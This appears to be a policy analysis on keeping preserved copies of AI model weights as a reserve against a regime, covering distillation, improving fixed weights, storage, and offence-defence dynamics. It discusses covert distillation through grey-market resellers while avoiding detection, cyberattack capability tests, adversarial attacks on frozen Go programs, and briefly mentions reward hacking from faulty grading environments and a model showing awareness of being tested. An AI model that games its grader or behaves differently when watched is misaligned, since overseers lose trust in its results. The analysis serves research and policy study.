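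That experiment shows that a company can do without a teacher, but it doesn't rule out a delay. According to Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Interconnects, losing access would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese companies and would hurt independent ones more than large firms with plenty of their own data. ByteDance is the closest comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Nobody has measured how much slower it was, and ByteDance differs from its smaller rivals in too many other ways for a simple comparison.

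Trends over time don't show how important distillation is either. SemiAnalysis found that open models caught up in about half the time with each new generation, from 8.5 months for the first reasoning models to roughly five to six for recent ones built for long tasks. It names distillation as one reason secrets don't last. But Lambert thinks distillation was becoming less important over the same period.

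Computing power may matter more than distillation to some companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation probably takes a few months off the lag of companies that have their own researchers and chips. The figure of five to seven months is more likely too high than too low, because it assumes that the companies would find no substitute for distillation.

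### The copy as a teacher

A preserved copy makes an unusually good teacher. Because the holder has the weights, no provider can hide the reasoning, limit the number of questions or ban the account. The holder can also train the student on the teacher's full output probabilities as well as its text. Someone whose copy needs a rack of specialised chips could train a much smaller student for a narrow job and run it on ordinary hardware. Judging by R1's students, this would work well for mathematics and badly for tasks that need wide knowledge.

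Distilling a preserved copy into a student model does not bring the holder closer to the frontier, because the student learns what the copy can already do, including its mistakes. To gain the abilities of newer models, the copy has to be trained on their outputs, and how well that works depends on the holder's access to those models.

### Full access to the leader's models

A holder that could question a newer model without limit and see its reasoning could repeat what DeepSeek did with R1 each time the leader released a better model. The copy would still trail, because collecting the data and training on it takes time, but the gap would not have to keep growing.

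A simple model shows why. Say the frontier gains *r* points between one round of distillation and the next, and each round closes a fraction *k* of the gap. The gap just before a round then settles where the gain and the loss balance, at

*g* = *r*/*k*.

The frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, or 7 every six months. If a round of distillation every six months closed half the gap, the gap would approach 14 points before each round and 7 after it. Without distillation or any other improvement, the same copy would be 42 points behind after three years.

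The value of one half is invented, and the true fraction would probably shrink over the years because the copy's size is fixed while its teachers may keep growing. R1's students show how far a smaller model can fall short of its teacher. The capacity gap could also make a very advanced model a poor teacher for a very old copy, in which case the holder might do better with a teacher only a generation or two ahead.

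Few people have the developer's permission for this kind of access. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, points out that American companies may not use GPT or Claude outputs in this way. A holder who could download the newer model's weights would have a different kind of permission, but would usually do better to run the newer model and retire the old copy.

### Secret or limited access

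The grey market shows that secret access is possible on a large scale. Uren reports prices 70% to 90% below the official ones, partly because resellers also sell their customers' logs to companies that want them for distillation. A holder would need far fewer exchanges than Alibaba's 151 million. R1's students were trained on 800,000 examples, only about twice what Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi over 20 days.

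The quality of what a holder gets this way is uncertain. Some resellers charge for a frontier model but send the requests to a cheaper one. The leader may also be altering its answers to accounts it suspects, which a small group would have trouble noticing. Defences that only inconvenience a company with thousands of accounts could defeat a group that has ten.

Being caught distilling is more dangerous for people who keep weights as a reserve against a regime than for those distilling a company's model. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers from the data attached to their requests. A company that finds a distiller can only close accounts or complain to its government, but a regime that controls the leader could arrest people and search for the preserved weights. A holder in hiding might reasonably decide never to query the leader's models.

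Learning from an open-weight model is safer because the holder can run it privately. According to Sequoia Capital, the American AI company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. If Moonshot had learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability would have reached Inkling indirectly. A holder could teach an old copy a particular skill the same way, but would get it later and only for as long as someone kept releasing good open models.

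### No access

If only the holder loses access to the leader's models, it can still learn from open-weight developers, who can still learn from the leader. But if the leader shuts everyone out, for instance by keeping its best models to itself, the open-weight developers lose their teacher too.

The four-month lag is a poor guide to this second situation, because Epoch AI measured it between January and May 2026, when several of the companies behind the best open models were, according to Anthropic, querying Claude on an industrial scale. Even a lag of nine to eleven months would apply only to companies that keep hiring researchers and buying chips. Someone who holds a copy of the weights, with fixed computing power and perhaps no researchers, would have no stable lag.

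Nobody has yet observed a complete cut-off, and the nearest example is ambiguous. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempts to distil it. Ruberry reports that by the end of September, less than six months after AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. This could mean that a developer can catch up with a model it has never been able to query, but it doesn't show that a developer can do so without a teacher, because Z.ai had been learning to hack from another American company's best model.

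A holder who expects to lose access to newer models can prepare by storing a large collection of a newer model's answers and reasoning with the weights. The collection would not improve with time, but training an older copy on it could bring that copy closer to the newer model's level at any later date. To go beyond that level, the holder would have to rely on human experts and on the method DeepSeek used to train a version of R1 without a teacher, which requires computing power and problems whose answers a program can check.

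## How much a holder can improve fixed weights

The holder of a preserved model can try to improve it, as developers often do for months with a finished model before they replace its base (the model as it stands after pretraining). The holder can change the weights through further post-training or continued pretraining. Better agent software, more computation per answer and access to new documents can also improve results without changing the weights.

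Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the agent software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. The holder inherits the pretraining and can work on the other two for a small fraction of what pretraining costs.

### Gains on an unchanged base

Pretraining loss helps to separate a better base from better post-training, because it doesn't depend on anything the developer does after pretraining. It is the average of

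−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%.

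The finished models score far apart on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, with GPT-4o at 127, o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149 (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). These figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer. Scores also rose from 130 to about 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although all three had a loss of 0.279.

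The table uses Epoch AI's public scores from May 2026, which put the gain from GPT-4o to o3 at 18 points instead of 22.

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Gain in ECI | Frontier's gain in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o3 | 8 months | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 5 months | 9.1 | 4.4 |
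| GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | 8 weeks | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The evidence that each pair shares a base is stronger for some pairs than for others. OpenAI does not disclose which base each model uses, and AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders guess from the price and the training data cutoff. Two different bases can also have the same loss. DeepSeek built the first R1 on V3's base. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in all and the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴, a difference too small to train a new base of similar size. For GLM-5.1, the main evidence is timing, since eight weeks is very short for a new pretraining run. Its gain is also smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

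All four later models gained about as much as the frontier did over the same period, or more. But the first three pairs include the switch from short answers to long reasoning, which a developer can make only once. DeepSeek's releases give some idea of the gains after that switch. Its score rose 6.6 points between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, while the frontier rose 10.6. Epoch AI's compute estimate for V3.2 is only 27% above that for V3, so V3.2 was probably built on the same base too.

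A broader estimate gives a similar rate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, controlling for the quality of their base models as measured by pretraining loss. At a fixed loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models.

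If the open-weight frontier rises by about 14 points a year, as the overall frontier does, 52% of that is about 7 points. A holder who could add 7 points a year would halve the gap's growth rate. A copy that was at the frontier when stored would be about 20 points behind after three years instead of 42.

Few holders could do this. The developers in Ivanov's data had research teams, large clusters of chips, each other's published methods and, in many cases, a stronger model to learn from. A holder with one server and a few programmers could apply methods that the industry had already worked out, but should expect little further improvement after that.

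### What further post-training costs

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the copy on worked examples, takes less compute than any other way of changing the weights. By the 6*ND* rule, one pass over 4 billion tokens of examples takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations for a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as R1 does. A server with eight H200 chips, each performing perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do that in about three days. Updating every weight requires several times as much memory as running the model, so someone with one server would freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. The examples are harder to get than the chips. Experts can write them, or the copy can produce answers that a program checks, but somebody has to know the subject well enough to choose the problems.

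Reinforcement learning probably produced most of the gains in the table, and it costs much more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says o1, o3 and GPT-5 came from applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem and get back a single pass or fail.

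Epoch AI's estimates for V3 and the first R1 differ by about 2 × 10²³ operations. The eight-chip server would need two years to perform that many, and a cluster of 100 chips would need about two months. The server would need about seven years to reach the May 2025 version. These times are rough, because the difference between two rounded estimates could easily be wrong by half, and chips work less efficiently when generating attempts than in ordinary training.

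The holder would also need environments, each consisting of tasks, a place to attempt them and a program that grades the result. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands. A mistake in a grading program can teach a model to earn the score without doing the work, and Kaplan links some of Anthropic's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. A small group that can't test its environments properly might raise the copy's scores while making the copy less trustworthy.

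### More attempts and better agent software

A holder can get more from the weights without training at all. The simplest method is to let the copy try several times and keep an answer that works. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In practice, repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a task tends to fail it every time. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (Rasyidi and Faiz, 2026) tested 17 models on writing short programs with Qiskit, a software kit for quantum computers. On the newest version of Qiskit, the small model GLM 4.7 Flash succeeded in 25% of single attempts. Three attempts raised its success rate to 40%, but independent attempts would have raised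 it to 57%. For Claude Opus 4.7, three attempts raised the rate from 85% to 88%, compared with over 99% if the attempts had been independent.

Three attempts also take three times as much compute as one, and the method works only if the holder can tell which attempt succeeded. Running a program is often enough to check it, but a person has to judge a political analysis or a translation. Longer reasoning also takes more compute. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model's ability to make good use of a long chain of thought, so the holder needs the extra compute for every answer.

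Writing agent software takes programmers but hardly any chips, and much of it is free to download. The Qiskit study offers a rough comparison. Rasyidi and Faiz ran GPT-5.4 both through its plain interface and through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. On the newest version of Qiskit, the success rate rose from 70% to 82% with the agent. On the two older versions, the agent made almost no difference. The agent had no limit on the length of its answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

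Larger gains were common a few years ago. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed tools, prompting methods, agent software, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these raised benchmark scores as much as training with five times the computation would have, and some as much as training with more than twenty times the computation. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have since built many of these techniques into post-training. For example, a reasoning model works step by step without a special prompt, so someone who stores one today can gain less from these techniques than a GPT-4 user could in 2023.

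New agent software may also work poorly with an old copy, because it may be built for models that can call tools in a particular format and follow a plan for hundreds of steps. A copy without these skills would need fine-tuning, and might still stall partway through long tasks, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulated network attack.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining means training the model further on next-token prediction with new text. The compute required depends almost entirely on how much text the holder uses. For a model like Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion weights per token, training on a billion tokens of recent news, manuals and research papers takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 17 hours on the eight-chip server. That might be enough to update the copy's knowledge of one field. Improving the base model in general takes trillions of tokens, and 5 trillion would occupy the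 same server for over nine years.

Moonshot may have extended pretraining on a large scale between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 1.6 × 10²⁴ more operations (38% more), and it scored 2.6 points higher. Post-training probably changed as well, so the extra pretraining may not account for the whole gain. Such a run is within the budget of a company or government but not of a small group.

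Further training can also damage a model. If it trains only on new material, it tends to lose some of its older skills, so developers usually mix in text of the kind it saw before. A holder without the original data would have to put together a substitute and test whether it worked.

### The limit set by the base

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, post-training a fixed base model must eventually stop improving it, but nobody knows when. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. By Epoch AI's scores, that progress was about 28 points.

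Someone with GPT-4's weights might not have been able to gain all 28, because the later bases may have had other advantages that loss on a sample of code doesn't measure. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison. Still, the figures suggest that a base of GPT-4's quality could be improved much further than anyone could have shown in 2023.

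A model with a weaker base can even outscore one with a better base if it gets more post-training. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale against o3's 149. GPT-5 scored about 12 points more than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's scale, despite using roughly a sixth of its training computation. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. A holder with a good post-training method might therefore get an old model to beat a newer one whose developer neglected post-training.

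The leader is unlikely to neglect this work, and has also been getting better base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 47%. On different text, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for the three Sonnet models to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. ECI scores have not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss, so the same drop in loss does not always add the same amount of ability. But the leader can use the same techniques as a holder, on a 2026 base instead of a 2025 one.

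Stronger base models may also respond better to the same training. Anthropic post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as a group and measured their misbehaviour in automated tests. The score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable, which has the strongest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested.

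How much a holder can improve a copy also depends on the stage of training at which it was saved. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.7 points higher. The next version of R1 took four months to add 2.3 points. A frontier model from late 2026 has already had heavy reinforcement learning, and its developer has made the easy gains. Those gains are in the weights, so the model is still better to store than a raw base model, but its holder has less reason to expect large improvements afterwards.

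### Files to keep with the weights

The best reserve would contain the base model as well as the finished one. Reinforcement learning strengthens some ways of answering and suppresses others, and nobody can reliably reverse this with the finished weights alone. A holder who has the base can redo the post-training when a better recipe appears. The base also offers some protection against a hidden loyalty, but only if the loyalty was added during post-training.

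The table gives rough sizes for a model with a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text.

| Files | Approximate size | What a holder loses without them |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 1 terabyte | The working model |
| Base weights | 1 terabyte | The chance to redo post-training |
| Architecture code, tokenizer and prompt format | Less than a gigabyte | Time, and possibly any use of the weights |
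| Post-training examples, environments and grading programs | Gigabytes to terabytes | A tested way to teach new skills |
| Pretraining text | 40 terabytes | A safe mixture for continued pretraining |
| Optimizer state | 12 terabytes | A smooth restart of pretraining |
| Private tests and notes on experiments | Less than a gigabyte | Knowledge of what works and what has already failed |

The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The optimizer state is a set of running averages and high-precision weights that the training software stores, which takes up about 12 bytes per weight. A developer can continue pretraining without the optimizer state, but the first stretch is likely to be unstable or wasteful.

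All of this would fit on a few shelves of ordinary hard drives. Which parts are worth keeping depends on how much computing power the holder expects to have. A group with one server would have little use for the pretraining text and the optimizer state, because it could never repeat more than a tiny fraction of pretraining. It could use the base model, the post-training examples and the grading programs right away. The notes and private tests take up almost no space and could save months of trial and error, though they only partly replace the people who wrote them.

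A developer has good reason to withhold the environments, training code and notes. A thief who took them along with the finished weights would have much of what is needed to build the next model, not just the one model, and so would a faction that opened a reserve for its own purposes. An escrow arrangement that covers only the finished weights is easier to negotiate, but it leaves the holder with a copy that is harder to improve.

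### Facts and software that go out of date

A copy's knowledge would go out of date even if no better models were released. The model may confidently describe a repealed law as still in force, or a former official as still in office. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use information it wasn't trained on. The search runs on ordinary computers, and a few extra pages in the prompt add little to the cost of an answer.

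Retrieval works well for isolated facts but less well when the model must combine many documents, because it has to reread them all for every task and may handle long texts poorly. Retrieval also fails if the model never searches because it doesn't detect that its knowledge is out of date.

Software ages in a similar way, and the Qiskit study measured the effect. Qiskit's designers renamed or removed many commands across versions 0.43 (April 2023), 1.3 (November 2024) and 2.0 (March 2025). Rasyidi and Faiz gave each model 50 tasks, specified the Qiskit version, and ran three programs per task. The table shows the percentage of programs that worked on the requested version.

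| Model | Training data end | Version 0.43 | Version 1.3 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 35 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | October 2024 | 37 | 19 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 43 | 13 | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | 57 | 42 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2025 | 72 | 43 | 85 |

The models with older data are also weaker in general, so comparing them with Claude Opus 4.7 would exaggerate the effect of age. Comparing each model's own scores on the oldest and newest versions is fairer. The three models whose data ended before version 1.3 averaged 29% on the oldest version and 16% on the newest. The eight whose data ran to at least version 2.0, all tested through the same kind of interface, went from 58% to 63%. Age therefore seems to have cut the older models' success rate by almost half. But Gemma 4, whose data ended two months before version 2.0 came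 out, did slightly better on that version than on version 0.43. Every model also did badly on version 1.3, including those whose data probably covered it.

Rasyidi and Faiz then tested how much documents could help. They gave models programs that worked on the version they were written for but failed on a newer one, along with the error message and notes on what had changed. With one attempt each, the 16 models tested through the same kind of interface fixed between 19% and 59% of the failures. The target version affected the results most. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 fixed every failure on version 2.0, while Llama 3.3 fixed about half. On version 1.3, the best model fixed only a third, and Llama 3.3 fixed none.

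Gemma 4 repaired programs for a version released after its training data ended, which is encouraging for a holder. Llama 3.3 had the same notes and did much worse, so a capable copy can make up for missing information far more easily than a weak one. The tests may overstate how well all the models did, because they checked only that a program ran and returned something, not that it did the right quantum calculation. On the other hand, a holder could probably fix more programs by letting the copy try again after each new error message.

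Someone who controls their own computers can also avoid the problem by storing the old software and its manuals with the weights. A copy that writes good programs for version 0.43 will keep doing so as long as version 0.43 runs. This doesn't help with other people's computers, where the copy needs current documentation. A holder who is offline or in hiding needs somebody to bring that documentation in.

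## When being behind matters and when it does not

A holder can give an old copy new documents and better agent software, but the copy will still fall behind a leader that keeps training new base models. How much that matters to the holder depends on what the copy is used for and what the leader does to stop that use.

### Strategic relevance

The strategic relevance of a preserved copy is the difference it makes to what its holder can achieve against a resisting leader. For a goal that the holder either reaches or misses, it is

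*R* = P(success with the copy) − P(success without it),

where both probabilities assume that the leader tries to prevent success. If an opposition movement would have a 30% chance of keeping its plans secret with the copy and a 10% chance without it, the copy's relevance for that goal is 20 percentage points.

"Without it" means using the next best alternative, such as human staff or a free open-weight model. A copy can therefore lose relevance when somebody else releases a better model, even if the leader does nothing. It can also become more relevant as it ages. If a regime cuts off every other AI service the opposition could use, the probability without the copy drops, and a three-year-old copy may make more difference than it did when new.

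The first probability depends on whether the task has a fixed standard or an opponent. In the formula CAISI uses, a better model elsewhere does not change the difficulty of a task with a fixed standard, but it makes a task with an opponent harder if the opponent uses that model.

Pilz and colleagues give an example of each case. Being behind matters little for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a new one is hardly more useful than an old one. It matters in algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program can take profits that a slower one misses, however good the slower one is.

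Many tasks are harder to classify. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets", but counts hacking a power grid as fixed-capability. A model that can break into today's grid will still be able to until the operator improves the grid's defences. For tasks like this, a preserved copy's useful life depends on how soon the opponent responds.

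### Seven uses of a copy

Most of the work of running a government in exile doesn't get harder as newer models appear. Its staff draft letters, keep accounts, translate laws and answer citizens' questions, and readers judge the results by whether they are correct and clear. A preserved model that does this well in 2026 will still do it well in 2030 if it has up-to-date documents. Being behind matters when the model handles material from the regime, such as a forged application, because a newer model may have written it specifically to get past an older one.

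Medicine is similar, since diseases don't get harder to diagnose when a rival trains a better model. Patients might do better with the newer model, but the old one can still help them as much as before. An engineered outbreak would be different. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker one helped to develop.

Being behind matters for only some parts of secure communication. If a copy writes a correct program for a sound encryption method, the program stays correct even if a better model exists elsewhere. But the leader's model can look for weaknesses in the phones and computers that run the program, work out from the timing of messages who is talking to whom, or trick a member of the group into revealing a password.

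Cyber defence depends more on the opponent. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that organisations with old software and too few security staff will not be safe even if they match today's best defenders, because AI will let attackers find and use flaws sooner than they can now. A holder who relies on an old copy is in much the same position. But some precautions work regardless of whose model is better. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that defenders can slow an attacker down by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts.

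Persuasion depends on the audience, and people don't become harder to convince whenever somebody trains a better model. A clear account of a massacre that the regime denies should be about as convincing in five years as it is today. But the regime can use its own model to compete for the same people's attention, tailor a reply to every claim, and possibly make forgeries that an old copy fails to detect. An old copy is therefore better suited to publishing facts than to answering propaganda as it appears.

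In weapons-related research, whether a weapon works depends on laws of nature that don't change, but whether it achieves anything also depends on the other side's defences. Where defence is difficult, an old model could stay dangerous for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. This is a reason to worry about a reserve, because the preserved copy would be just as dangerous in other hands.

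Whether being behind matters for rebuilding an AI programme depends on the goal. A copy can write code, produce training examples and teach smaller models, and the leader's progress makes none of those jobs harder. An old copy and a supply of chips may be enough to start with if the holder wants working AI that doesn't depend on the regime, but a holder who wants to catch up with the leader has to match a frontier that keeps advancing.

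### Small gaps in long contests

When a task has many steps, a modest gap in ability can decide the outcome. Suppose that the leader's model succeeds at each step of a plan 90% of the time, and that the holder's copy is 460 points behind on CAISI's scale, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind GPT-5.5. The leader's odds are 9 to 1, and the gap divides them by about 12.5, so the copy's are 0.72 to 1, which is a success rate of about 42%. If the plan has ten steps and all of them must succeed, the chances are

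0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35% for the leader's model and 0.42¹⁰ ≈ 0.02% for the copy.

The leader's model is only about twice as likely to succeed at one step, but about 2,000 times as likely to complete the plan.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice a model that understands a problem well enough for the first step is more likely to manage the second. In the extreme case, where a model manages either every step or none, the chances are 90% and 42%. The calculation also allows only one attempt per step. The table shows what happens if a model can recognise a failure and retry the step.

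| Conditions for each of the ten steps | Leader's model | Older copy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35% | 0.02% |
| Up to three attempts | 99% | 11% |
| Up to five attempts | over 99% | 50% |
| Any number of attempts, but the opponent notices one failure in five and ends the plan | 80% | 9% |

With five free attempts per step, the copy is more likely to finish than the leader's model is with one. Real retries help less, as the Qiskit tests showed, and an opponent who watches for failures removes most of the benefit, as the last row shows. Retries are therefore most useful for work the holder can do in private.

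The rules of a contest matter as much as its length. In comparisons of professional work, Claude Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 about 63% of the time. If two sides this unequal played 101 independent rounds, the stronger side would win the majority more than 99% of the time. But the weaker side would also have about a 99% chance of winning at least one round out of ten. A holder with an old copy should therefore prefer goals for which one success is enough and failures do little harm, such as getting a report past a censor. Staying hidden for years is a much worse prospect because a single failure can end the effort.

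### The joint test of Kimi K3

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it was only 5.2 ECI points behind the best released model. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability that month and found much larger differences.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
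| Exploit tasks that reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

In the most severe outcome, the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 completed about 60% as many steps as the leading models but finished the attack only about a sixth as often. The samples are small, so a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 exploit tasks about one time in 20, and ten attempts at the network are too few to measure a completion rate precisely.

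The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test had a fixed standard. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access. A defender who responded with a newer model would probably widen the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models, since failed attempts would then have consequences.

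### A target that does not change

The opponent may have the same model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a regime that controls the developer of a closed model has the original weights. The opponent can then run the model in private as often as it likes to search for inputs that make it fail, and the holder's copy does not adapt in response.

A frozen Go program can lose badly to an opponent trained against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent for KataGo, the strongest public Go program, by having it play repeatedly against frozen versions. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about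 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Yet the opponent was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. It had found a blind spot in KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

More computation per move made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when searching 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the winning strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time.

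KataGo's developers then began training it on ring positions, and the original opponent almost stopped winning. After more training against the updated program, the opponent won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold:

- KataGo's developers had continued the training on ring positions through 2023. A new opponent beat the December version in 91% of games with a different trick, after using 6% as much training computation as KataGo.
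- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. The final KataGo rarely lost to the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games with less than 5% of its computation.
- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to ring attacks as well.

Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in a fighting game, a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its matches against the fixed players produced by every method it compared.

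It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be unusually easy to defend, because the rules limit an attacker's options and the programs play far better than people. The risk to a preserved copy probably depends most on how much of its input the opponent controls. A copy that translates the holder's own documents gives the leader little opportunity to attack, while one that reads messages from strangers or guards a network is always exposed.

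A holder can reduce the risk by hiding which model it uses and by retraining the copy privately. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. A leader with only the original weights would have a similar but probably smaller difficulty with the retrained copy, because it would still resemble the original.

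### Thresholds that the leader can raise

The main argument for keeping old copies is that many abilities become useful at an absolute threshold. Pilz and colleagues give the example of language models, which could not power a chatbot until they could write coherent text. A preserved copy never drops below a threshold it has passed. On this view, the holder should care about which abilities the frontier had reached when the copy was stored and can largely ignore how far the frontier has moved since.

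However, a leader with better AI can raise the thresholds that a holder of older weights must meet. Toner calls the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". AISI likewise describes the lag of four to seven months in hacking as time for defenders to prepare. Toner wants society to use such periods to prepare for terrorists, for example by helping infrastructure operators rework their security and by using the best models to build new defensive tools.

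A regime could do the same against an opposition. It would often have longer to prepare, since it could test the original model from the day training ended, while the copy might sit in storage for years. The regime wouldn't have to find the copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, so those who have the capability keep it.

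Some people argue that the newest models can always defend against older ones. Toner thinks this works "to some extent in some cases". Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simple model of when it would work for software. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, and that both search at random. The attacker can then expect to know

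*S* = *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that the defender has not fixed. If both sides' efforts grow equally, *S* rises until each side finds half the flaws and then falls to zero. More investment therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A preserved copy's ability to find flaws stays fixed while the leader's grows. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the copy can find 40. If the holder attacks a leader that also finds 40, the holder can expect to have 24 usable flaws that the leader has not found. That number falls to 8 when the leader finds 80, and to none when it finds all 100. If the copy is defending against a leader that can find every flaw, the leader has 60 left to use, and one may be enough. The copy would then be useless for attack, and worth little for defence unless a break-in needed several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility,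 used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

The searches would not be random. A newer model probably finds most of what an older one finds, so the leader could close off the copy's opportunities even sooner than the formula implies. But programmers introduce new flaws as they write new software, and owners often leave known flaws unfixed. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. If a regime's ministries and police stations are equally careless, an old copy could remain useful against them long after it can no longer breach the leader's best-defended systems.

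The relative speed of attack and defence also matters. In the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, small changes in how fast defenders detect an attacker, relative to how fast the attacker gets past each defence, correspond to exponential changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can compensate for lost speed by adding layers of defence, and the number needed grows only linearly. A holder whose copy has become slow compared with the leader's model could therefore protect a network for longer by adding barriers, some of which need no AI.

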